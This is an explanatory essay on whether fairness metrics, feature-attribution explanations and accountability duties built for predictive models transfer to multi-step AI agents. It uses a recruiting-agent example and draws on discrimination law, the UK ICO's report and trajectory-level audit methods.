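# Do fairness and transparency principles designed for predictive models transfer to AI agents?

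## What the principles were designed for and how an agent differs

Algorithmic fairness, transparency and accountability are principles for computer systems whose output affects people's lives. Researchers developed much of the technical content of these principles in the 2010s for predictive models, which map one input to one output, such as a credit score, a risk rating for a defendant or a yes or no on a job application. An AI agent is a newer kind of system that uses a language model to pursue a goal through several steps, calling tools and acting on what it observes. It may search the web, write to people, negotiate a price or book a meeting, under authority that someone has delegated to it.

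People disagree about whether fairness and transparency principles designed for predictive models carry over to agents. Some think existing duties cover agents. Others would keep the principles but apply them to whole sequences of actions. Sceptics think the usual fairness metrics depend on conditions that agents do not meet, and some would start instead from the rules that govern human representatives.

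### One input, one output

A predictive model can be written as y = f(x). Suppose an accounting firm uses one to screen job applications. The input x is the data on one applicant, such as degree, certificates and years of experience. The function f is a rule that the developer (the company that builds the model) has fitted to past cases. The output y is a score, or a "select" or "reject" once the deployer (the organisation that uses the model, here the firm) has set a cut-off. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the output is about.

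Because f handles every applicant separately, the firm can record its outputs in one column of a table with one row per person. It also needs a column for the applicant's group and one for the true outcome, such as whether the applicant was qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call metrics "oblivious" if they depend only on these three columns, and not on the features or the inner workings of f.

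With a yes-or-no output, each person lands in one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. A true positive is a qualified applicant whom the model selects, and a false negative is a qualified applicant whom it rejects. A false positive is an unqualified applicant whom it selects, and a true negative is an unqualified one whom it rejects. A group fairness metric compares some ratio of these cells between groups. Three are standard:

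- Demographic parity holds when the selection rate, meaning everyone selected divided by everyone in the group, is the same in each group.
- Equalized odds holds when the true positive rate (the share of qualified people whom the model selects) and the false positive rate (the share of unqualified people whom it selects) are both the same in each group.
- Predictive parity holds when precision, the share of selected people who are in fact qualified, is the same in each group.

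Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants. Group A has 50 qualified applicants and group B has 20. The model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Qualified and rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 16 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 40 | 64 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
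| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |

Equalized odds holds exactly. Demographic parity fails, because group B's selection rate of 32% is only 64% of group A's 50%. That is below the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law that flags a selection process when one group's selection rate is under 80% of the highest group's. The rule has since spread well beyond employment and become a general convention in fairness research, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). Predictive parity also fails, because half of the people selected from group B turn out to be unqualified, compared with a fifth of those from group A. An interviewer who notices this has a reason to discount every selected candidate from group B.

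To raise precision in group B to 80% while still selecting 16 of its 20 qualified members, the model can select only 4 unqualified ones. Its false positive rate in group B then falls to 5%, compared with 20% in group A, so the model no longer satisfies equalized odds. The selection rate in group B also drops to 20%. If the firm instead wants equal selection rates and selects 50 people from group B, at least 30 of them must be unqualified, however good the model is, because the group has only 20 qualified members.

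### Why the metrics conflict

The general result comes from a piece of algebra in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. Write PPV for precision, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate. In a group of N people the model selects (1 − FNR) × p × N qualified members and FPR × (1 − p) × N unqualified ones. Among the people selected, the ratio of unqualified to qualified is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Put these together and

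FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group B that is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2, as in the table. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, whatever the cut-off and whatever the design of f.

Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that gives US courts a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that its tool satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk label corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data that ProPublica published, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended,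 so a tool with predictive parity had to have different error rates for the two groups. The algebra takes those base rates as given, so it doesn't account for discrimination that may already be in them, for example when they are computed from arrests or past hiring managers' ratings.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel theorem for scores, using three conditions. Calibration within groups means that about 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 turn out to have the property being predicted, and likewise for other scores. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for people who lack it. All three can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups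 have equal base rates.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, recount that researchers studying educational and employment tests had already found several definitions of fairness incompatible in the 1960s and 1970s. They then show a stronger conflict. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy even two of the three families of criteria (equal distribution of scores, equal error rates, equal meaning of a score). For example, demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the score carries no information about the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) likewise finds that anyone who insists on both ends up selecting at random.

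It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, point out that practitioners seldom demand exact equality. They argue that, with a margin of a few percentage points, many models satisfy several criteria at once, even when base rates differ moderately. They also found that a tight limit on places, such as a fixed number of interview slots, can make such models easier to find. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, instead read the literature as showing that the metrics cannot be reconciled in real settings, even approximately.

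The example suggests that the answer depends on the model's accuracy and how the gap is measured. If precision rises to 95% in both groups and the true positive rate stays at 80%, the false positive rates are about 4.2% and 1.1%. An employer who tolerates a gap of five points would treat these rates as equal, but their ratio is still four to one, as it was at 80% precision. Few people will mind that an unqualified member of group A has a better chance of a job interview, but the same ratio would be unacceptable if the output were a detention order.

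Someone therefore has to choose a metric, and the choice depends on what happens after the output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three cases. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look. Equal false positive rates may matter most for detention, since a false positive is a person in custody who would not have offended. Calibration may matter most for a clinical score that a physician reads against a single threshold. In hiring, demographic parity has legal support, but Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to it. It permits a firm to pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each group. It also rules out the perfect predictor, which in the example would select 50 people from group A and 20 from group B.

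### Changing only the name

Every metric so far is oblivious, meaning that it uses only the joint statistics of output, group and outcome. Hardt and colleagues prove that two models can produce the same joint statistics for quite different reasons, one that looks fair and one that does not, and that no oblivious metric can distinguish them. Deleting the group column from the input does little to make a model fair, because other features often encode the group.

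The counterfactual test examines the reasons for a decision more directly. The tester changes only a signal of group membership, usually a name, and checks whether the result changes. In hiring, the test predates machine learning. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious resumes, each with either a very African American sounding name or a very White sounding one. Resumes with White names received 50% more callbacks.

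In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the test on fourteen large language models. They built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real US job postings. The two profiles in a pair had identical education and work history and differed only in name. Each model played a hiring manager and answered only yes or no to whether the candidate should advance to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, said yes to White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black-sounding names. It gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, and in 953 of those it said yes to the candidate with the White-sounding name. No model released from 2024 on significantly favoured White-sounding names. Most slightly favoured Black-sounding names. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B.

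Comparing individual pairs reveals changes that the averages hide. For Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the name changed the answer in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Most of those changes offset each other, so they don't show up in the three-point gap between the averages. Some may reflect sensitivity to individual names rather than race, but the effect on the applicant is the same.

The set-up also shows that a language model is not automatically an agent. Gao and colleagues set the models to always give the same answer to the same input, switched off written reasoning where a model had it, and accepted a single word as output. This in effect turned each model into a function, y = f(x), which made the comparison so clean.

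Swapping only the name on a resume is a rather limited counterfactual test. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different group. That person might then have gone to another school and held other jobs, so the whole resume could differ. Working out how it would differ requires a causal model of society, which people will argue about. Name swaps still catch disparities that totals miss. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites 2026 work by Sariola and colleagues in which rebalanced hiring data seemed to give parity on traditional metrics, while data from audit studies still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%.

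### Explaining an output and answering for it

For a predictive model, transparency has mostly meant explaining a single output to someone. The usual tool is feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a share of the influence on that output, and two methods are used most.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining a model's individual predictions without using its internal workings. To explain one applicant's score, LIME makes many copies of the application, removes some elements from each, and runs the model on them. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For a patient whom a model labels as having flu, they might show that sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue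 counted against it. The paper also applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic.

SHAP, introduced in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose a model scores applicants on two features, a certificate and years of experience. The average score is 0.40, and one applicant scores 0.70. Revealing the certificate first raises the expected score to 0.60, and experience then adds 0.10. Revealing experience first raises it to 0.55, and the certificate then adds 0.15. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orderings, so the certificate gets 0.175 and experience gets 0.125. These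 shares add up to 0.30, the difference between the applicant's score and the average. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only this rule meets three modest conditions, one of which is that the shares add up exactly to that difference.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the behaviour, and an explanation can read well without being faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues require only local faithfulness, meaning that the short formula must behave like the model for inputs close to the one being explained. Anyone who can run f can check this, and running f takes little compute. Their software took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a thousand-tree model, using 5,000 altered copies of the input.

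Accountability must be owed to someone, but metrics and attributions are not addressed to anyone in particular. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because a firm can publish its error rates without anybody having the standing to question them. The forum need not punish anyone, but Bovens insists that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor would only be handing over information.

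There are many other definitions of accountability. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) cite a review that counted 113 in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. They find a rough consensus on the stages of accountability (information, debate and judgement) and add that judgement can lead to redress or compensation as well as sanctions. They also report agreement that accountability applies to those who perform tasks for others. Its history therefore differs from that of the fairness metrics, since stewards and ministers had to account for delegated work long before machines scored job applications.

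When a firm uses a predictive model, the actor is easy to identify because the firm set the cut-off and rejected the applicant. The firm can use the model's metrics and attributions to account for its decision, and a court or regulator can be the forum.

### The agent loop

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a predictive model, written as y = f(x), with the way an agent runs.

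1. The agent starts in a state s0. This holds the instruction, the available tools and anything in memory.
2. The language model produces an action a0, which may be a search query, a message or a command to some other program.
3. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns an observation o0, such as a page of results, an error or somebody's reply.
4. The observation goes into the state, which is now s1, and the model produces the next action a1.
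5. The cycle repeats until the task is finished, a limit is reached or a person steps in.

The whole run is a trajectory, written τ = (s0, a0, o0, s1, a1, o1, …, sT). The trace is the stored record of the trajectory, including the tool calls, their results and any written reasoning. Chaduvula and colleagues count a system as a predictor if people assess it on a single output, even if it takes many internal steps to produce that output. An agent's success or failure depends on the full trajectory.

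*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of an agentic system, which requires tool access, persistent memory, multi-step planning and self-correction. It cites a McKinsey survey in which 23% of respondents were scaling up such systems and another 39% were experimenting with them.

Instead of scoring the applications that come in, the accounting firm could tell an agent to find candidates for an accounting job and book interviews. The agent searches a site of professional profiles and gets, say, 200 results. It ranks them, keeps 40 and writes to those people, wording each message to suit the profile. Fifteen reply. The agent follows up with some of the people who didn't reply, but not all of them. It asks two of the people who replied for more information about their certificates, offers times from the firm's calendar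 and books eight interviews.

The agent's ranking step is a predictive model. It takes a profile and returns a position, and everything above applies to it without modification. However, much of what surrounds that step has changed.

First, the agent takes many actions towards the same person. A candidate may appear in the search, rank 38th, get a message, not answer and never get a reminder. Each step narrows the field, and whether any one of them legally counts as "the decision" is a separate question. People the search never returned do not appear in any table.

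An agent also chooses from actions that nobody listed beforehand. A screening model has two possible outputs, and the confusion matrix has a cell for each combination of output and truth. An agent's message can be long or short, warm or stiff, and can mention the salary or leave it out.

Tools make an agent depend on other people's systems. The 200 profiles depend on how the site orders its results, which neither the firm nor the agent's developer controls. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which every add-on skill passes its own safety review but the combination still breaks a regulation. Tools also make actions hard to repeat. LIME can run a model on 5,000 altered applications because running the model changes nothing outside it. If an agent sent a candidate even three altered messages, it would change the situation being studied, and experiments on explaining agents have to work around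 that.

An agent's memory allows its interactions with one person to affect how it treats another. The function f gives an applicant the same score regardless of who came before. In a trajectory, the third candidate's reply becomes part of the state in which the agent writes to the thirtieth. If two early candidates complain about the commute, the agent may start to skip profiles from the same part of town, and so treat a later candidate differently from an earlier one with an identical profile.

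Finally, the agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The firm can use or ignore a score, but when the agent writes to a candidate or books an appointment, it does so in the firm's name and can commit the firm. Delegated authority is the permission to act with these effects, within limits, and the firm may learn only afterwards how the agent used it. The candidate has no obligation to the firm's agent and may well use their own agent to reply.

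## The view that existing duties already cover agents

On this view, the duties belong to the organisation that uses the system. Discrimination law limits how an employer may choose people, and data protection law limits how an organisation may use information about them, whether a clerk, a spreadsheet, a scoring model or an agent does the work. An agent can't pay damages or appear before a regulator. If an accounting firm's duties lapsed when it handed recruiting to an agent, nobody would owe the candidates anything, and every employer would have a reason to do the same.

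The laws are also broad enough to support this reading. The UK's main data protection law, the UK GDPR, regulates "processing", meaning any operation on personal data, automated or not. When the recruiting agent retrieves 200 profiles, ranks them, mentions someone's certificate in a message and stores the reply, it processes personal data at every step. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and it covers "employment practices" of any kind. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) cites a judge's remark in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over applicant-screening software, that the federal anti-discrimination statutes do not distinguish between delegating a function to software and delegating it to a person.

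### The Information Commissioner's report

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, took this position in a January 2026 report on agentic AI. It wrote that organisations "remain responsible for data protection compliance" of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems.

Most of the eight risks that the ICO calls novel look like older problems that grow with automation. Organisations will make more automated decisions. Agents will process more personal information than a task needs, and their data flows will be harder to explain and correct. Personal assistants will gather a lot of information about someone in one place. It was already hard to tell which company in a supply chain decides how to use data and which follows instructions, and agents make the chain longer.

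The other three risks are closer to being new kinds of risk. Someone who gives an agent an open-ended task may define its purpose so broadly that it excludes nothing. An agent may infer sensitive facts, such as a candidate's health or religion, that nobody asked it to look for. Finally, agents face new kinds of attack. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, gives examples from the full report, such as distorting an agent's goals or poisoning the data in its memory.

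One of the ICO's main findings is that an agent's design affects how the law applies to it. Suppose the accounting firm can choose between two versions of its recruiting agent. One can read the profile site and the firm's calendar. The other can also read the staff database and ten years of email, in case something there proves useful. Both have the same task and legal duties, but the second is much harder to defend because data protection law limits processing to what the purpose requires. The developer of a predictive model chooses its input features before the model is used. An agent chooses some of its inputs as it runs, so limits on its access are needed to restrict what data it uses. The ICO suggests letting users select the tools and databases an agent can reach, masking some data, and requiring a person's approval before the agent opens personal information.

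The transparency duties apply too. Under the UK GDPR, an organisation that obtains someone's data from elsewhere must normally tell that person within a month, or in its first message if it writes to them sooner. The agent can do this for the 40 people it contacts, but the other 160 may hear nothing, even though the trace contains their names and the reasons for dropping them. The law makes an exception where informing people would take disproportionate effort, but a firm would find that difficult to argue when its agent can write 160 messages in a few minutes.

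Fairness in data protection law mostly means using people's data in ways they would reasonably expect and without unjustified harm to them. It is not one of the group metrics. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the ICO worries that an agent that learns from its surroundings may drift from its original scope and start to use data in unexpected ways.

The ICO concedes that it remains unclear whether organisations can monitor agents effectively at scale, although techniques exist for reviewing what an agent does, live or afterwards. This weakens the case that existing duties already cover agents, because the accountability principle in the UK GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. A firm that can't monitor its agent still has this duty but may have no way to meet it. The ICO also doubts that end users can always take on the governance of an agent, so suppliers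 may have to build in the controls before anyone deploys it.

The report is early thinking and explicitly not formal guidance. In May 2026 the ICO promised "dedicated guidance on agentic AI" as part of its work for 2026/27. It does not appear to have published this by early December, though its working year runs to the end of March. According to TechRound (2026), the UK's competition regulator issued compliance guidance in March for traders that deploy AI agents. For now, data protection law applies to a British firm that uses an AI agent for recruiting, but the firm has little official advice on how.

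### Selection in stages

Employers selected people in several steps long before AI, and US law developed rules for such selection. Title VII covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others without an adequate business reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, though neither was significantly related to the jobs. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

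A disparate-impact claim now has three steps, which the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

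Four federal agencies turned this into a procedure in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines cover everything from written tests to casual interviews. An employer first compares the groups' selection rates for the whole process, usually by the four-fifths rule. If those rates show an adverse impact, the employer examines each component to find the cause, and must show with evidence that the selection procedure is valid for the job. If they show no adverse impact, the agencies will usually leave the components alone.

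Starting with the total matters a great deal for an agent because small disparities multiply across stages. Suppose the recruiting agent considers 10,000 profiles from each of two groups over many searches, and at each of three stages group B's rate is 90% of group A's.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Ratio of rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put on the shortlist | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,500 of 10,000 (45%) | 0.90 |
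| Kept in conversation | 2,000 of 5,000 (40%) | 1,620 of 4,500 (36%) | 0.90 |
| Booked for an interview | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 729 of 1,620 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Whole process | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 729 of 10,000 (7.29%) | 0.729 |

If a process has three stages, each with a selection-rate ratio of 0.9, every stage passes the four-fifths rule but the whole process fails it, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Each stage would need a ratio of about 0.93 for the process to reach 0.8. With twelve stages, even 0.98 at each is too low, because the product is 0.785. A vendor that tests its ranking step, finds a ratio of 0.9 and advertises compliance with the four-fifths rule has therefore shown very little about whether the agent as a whole complies.

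The overall result can also hide a stage that disadvantages one group. Connecticut required state employees who wanted to become permanent welfare supervisors to pass a written test. Of the Black candidates, 26 of 48 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 Black candidates (23% of those who had taken the test) and 35 white candidates (13.5%). Among those who passed, the promotion rate for Black candidates was about 2.5 times the rate for white candidates, which brought the overall ratio to 1.7. Four Black employees who had failed the test sued, and the state answered that its final result was fair.

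In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected that defence by five votes to four. The majority held that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black candidates does not compensate someone excluded by an unjustified test. The Guidelines overlooked components only as a policy about which cases the agencies would pursue. The dissenters thought that disparate impact is by nature a claim about groups, so the court should look at how the group fared in the whole process.

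Under *Teal*, a firm that notices lopsided shortlists cannot fix the problem by instructing its recruiting agent to even out the interview list at the end. The people whom the ranking step had wrongly dropped would still have a claim, and choosing interviewees by race would itself be disparate treatment. The firm has to keep counts for each stage as well as for the whole process.

The Guidelines leave a gap at the start of the process, however, because they do not treat recruitment practices as selection procedures, and the people the agent finds on a profile site have not applied for anything. In one run, the agent searches the site, which looks like recruitment, and narrows 200 profiles to 40, which looks like selection. Even the search involves some selection, because its results are ranked. Title VII itself can apply to recruitment, but without the detailed method that the Guidelines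 provide for selection.

### When the agent chooses the stages

Connecticut designed its process, so it knew that its test was a stage. An agent may choose its stages during a run. It might rank the profiles and then write to the best 40 in one run, write to 60 people and rank those who reply in another, and add a filter for commuting distance halfway through a third. Each row in the table above would then mean something different from run to run, but a person who sues has to identify a particular practice.

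A similar problem arose in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). A bank had left promotions to its supervisors' judgement without formal criteria, and the Supreme Court held that disparate-impact analysis can apply to such discretion. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a court may also treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". A claim against the recruiting agent could therefore start from the overall ratio of 0.729.

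This only partly answers the objection. The plaintiff must first show that the elements can't be separated, and the firm can point to a trace that lists them one by one. It is unclear how a court would treat steps that are easy to separate within a run but differ between runs. Treating the process as a single practice also gives up the protection in *Teal*, since a later stage that offset the disparity from an earlier one would leave nothing to challenge.

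The firm can avoid much of this by deciding some of the stages itself. For example, it can require the agent to produce a shortlist before it writes to anyone, and count how many people from each group are on it. The ICO's advice to define the purpose of processing at each stage also depends on someone having decided what the stages are. But the firm then loses some of the flexibility it wanted from an agent.

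### A duty with little enforcement

A more practical objection is that a duty has little effect unless it is enforced, and the US government has largely stopped enforcing this one. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it national policy, as Chang quotes it, "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts", and directed agencies to deprioritise enforcement, including under Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, had already withdrawn its guidance on adverse impact in AI hiring tools in January 2025.

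The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement went further in 2026. On June 9 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent, and so push employers towards race-based decisions. In its view, selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and only practices with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. That month the EEOC also scrapped its enforcement priorities two years early, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green says the agency's focus is shifting from disparate impact to disparate treatment. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, as Law360 reported in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

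The government is close to rescinding the Uniform Guidelines too. By October the proposal was at the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. No final rule appears to have been issued by early December, so the Guidelines remain in place.

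None of this repeals Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch but does not bind the courts, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Experts cited in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) warn employers not to treat the change as permission to stop checking for adverse impact. The retreat applies equally to paper tests and agents, so it is not evidence that the principles fail to transfer to agents.

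The retreat in federal enforcement probably does more damage where agents are involved, though. Private lawsuits depend on people knowing they lost something. A rejected applicant knows, but someone the agent ranked 41st and never contacted doesn't know the job existed. The EEOC can investigate without waiting for a complaint, but this kind of enforcement has receded. The Office of Legal Counsel also objects that the Guidelines make the employer identify the component that caused a disparity. It wants the plaintiff to do so from the first pleading, before a court would normally order the firm to hand over the agent's trace.

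One standard test for unfairness, the four-fifths rule, measures impact and is losing its federal backing. The other, the counterfactual test, changes only the name and is closer to a test for disparate treatment, which the EEOC still pursues. Intent may be hard to prove when software made the choice, and in *Mobley* the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. The Office of Legal Counsel does accept statistics as one kind of evidence of intent. The weight given to statistics may soon change, since the Supreme Court is due to review disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute. Law360, in *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*, reports that the case could also affect employment law.

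## The view that the principles transfer if applied to whole sequences of actions

Even if everyone agrees that the accounting firm owes its candidates fair treatment and an explanation, somebody still has to decide what to measure and explain. Some researchers think that the aims of the older principles still apply to agents, but that the whole sequence of actions must be measured and explained instead of a single output.

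Chaduvula and colleagues take this view of explanations. The Bias Conduction Framework, a set of definitions and predictions about how bias enters an agent and reaches its actions, applies it to fairness. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) developed the framework, and in *AgentFairBench* they summarise it and build a benchmark on it. They accept that the framework is still subject to the impossibility results for fairness metrics, but think it adds a definite place in the run to apply a metric.

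### Testing one component by replay

The framework measures disparity at one component of an agent at a time, such as the step that picks a shortlist. The tester takes a recorded run, changes only the group signal that enters the component, runs it again and compares the two actions. In symbols,

Δ(c) = E[δ(a(g), a(g0))].

Here c is the component, a(g) is its action when the signal indicates group g, and a(g0) is its action when the signal indicates a reference group. The function δ measures how much the two actions differ. For a yes-or-no action, it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't, and for a score, it is the difference. E is the average over many cases. This applies the counterfactual test from the resume studies to a component within a run.

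In the recruiting agent's search step, the trace holds the 200 profiles that the site returned. The tester gives one profile a typically white name and then a typically Black one, leaves the other 199 unchanged, and has the agent choose its shortlist of 40 again each time. After doing this for all 200 profiles, the tester might find that the name changed the result for 12 people, so the flip rate Δ is 12/200, or 0.06. If 9 of the 12 made the shortlist only with the white name and 3 only with the Black name, white names have a net advantage of 3 percentage points. The tester should report both numbers because the flip rate doesn't show which names the agent favored.

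This test takes the 200 profiles as given. The agent wrote its search query before it saw any candidate, so that component has no names to swap. A query that requires experience at one of four large firms could exclude far more of one group than of another, and its component disparity would still be zero.

At the follow-up step, 25 of the 40 people have not replied and the agent reminds some of them. The tester freezes the run at this point, changes one person's name throughout the record, and asks the agent for its next action. To isolate the effect of the follow-up step, the tester leaves the first message otherwise unchanged. If the agent wrote a warm note to Emily but would have written a curt one to Lakisha, both versions still contain the warm note. A fair follow-up step therefore doesn't show that a candidate had a fair chance of reaching it.

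Component disparities can't simply be added to give a total, because flip rates can sum to more than one, which is the maximum for any flip rate. Morla and colleagues predict only that disparity will not shrink as an agent gains components, and that equal wording can hide unequal actions. Neither prediction held as expected in their tests. The tests used single model calls, so they could not trace a disparity to a step, and component replay remains mostly a definition.

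### Comparing groups along the way

Xu, Jin and Li (2026), in *DUCX*, examined multi-step runs without replaying them. They studied an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays using tools such as a classifier and a report generator. For each patient group, they estimated the probability that the agent calls tool j straight after tool i, then subtracted one group's table of probabilities from the other's. A similar study of a recruiting agent might compare how often it sends a reminder after getting no reply in each group.

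They also compared accuracy between groups within the runs that used a particular tool. For the image segmentation tool, accuracy differed by as much as 50 percentage points, far more than in the results overall. This comparison is weaker evidence than a name swap, because the agent may call the tool for harder cases in one group than in the other. Xu and colleagues write that fairness in agentic systems "is not a direct extension of model-level fairness", yet they still use equalized odds for the final answers, where the largest gap was about 21 points, between younger and older patients, with a confidence interval from 9 to 34.

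In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to hiring. They built committees of agents and gave them CVs that differed only in one signal, such as a name, a university or a career gap. They used group metrics for final decisions and counterfactual tests for matched CVs, and added procedural fairness, meaning equal treatment on the way to a decision. In the GPT-based committee, agents privately flagged gap-related cues for 94% of candidates with a career gap and 32% of those without one, but hire rates for the two groups differed little.

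An agent that picks eight interviewees from 200 profiles has much more room to reject candidates because of private suspicion than the committees had in a later experiment. Those committees hired about 93% of candidates in the baseline, which left little room for hire rates to differ, so the hiring outcomes are weak evidence that suspicion does no harm. The evidence of suspicion also has a weakness. The prompts asked agents for private assessments and for any investigations they would like, though nobody carried these out, and asking may have influenced the agents' behaviour.

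Measuring the steps is useful in practice because it shows where to intervene. Zhao and colleagues wrote instructions for the specific problems they had located, such as requiring job-related evidence before an agent treats a career gap as a risk. These instructions cut their combined measure of unfairness by 72% and changed the hire rate by less than two points. A general reminder to avoid bias made the measure slightly worse. The same team designed both the measure and the instructions, so an independent replication would be useful.

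### The Minimal Explanation Packet

A feature attribution shows which inputs influenced an output. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that the equivalent explanation for an agent would show why it took a particular action at a particular point, given the alternatives it had. They propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines an account of the agent's behaviour with the evidence behind it and checks on whether the account is reliable.

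| Part of the packet | Classifier that sorts job adverts | Agent that books a flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account | Feature attributions from SHAP or LIME | The trace, with reasoning steps linked to actions |
| Linked evidence | The advert's text, the predicted label and the model's confidence | The user's request, tool calls and their results, retrieved documents and changes to memory or plans |
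| Checks on reliability | Whether the top features keep their order when the input changes slightly | Flags for broken rules, such as misusing a tool or losing track of the state, and whether a replay gives a consistent result |

The recruiting agent ranked one candidate 38th, wrote to her once and never reminded her. The account might be that she did not reply and the agent sent reminders only to its top 20. The evidence would include the ranking, the message and the list of reminders. One check is whether the agent did send reminders only to the top 20. Chaduvula and colleagues want packets to flag mismatches between an agent's written reasoning and its actions, because the reasoning is only the agent's own report. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which the tester replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one, runs the agent from there and looks at whether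 its answer changes. If it doesn't, that step probably had little effect on the answer.

The packet suits an engineer or auditor better than the candidate. It may include other candidates' replies, which the firm can't freely show her. Someone would have to write her a shorter version, which would also need to be checked for faithfulness. The packet also covers only the agent's behaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a longer record, called decision–action lineage, which runs from the source data through the decision and action to the effect, with an entry for each handover between agents.

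### Counterfactuals over a trajectory

For a predictive model, a counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as one more year of experience. For an agent, the change is to an event in the run. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives the general formula. If U(τ) scores how a run τ turned out, the contribution of an event e is U(τ) minus the score after deleting or replacing e and rerunning the agent from that point.

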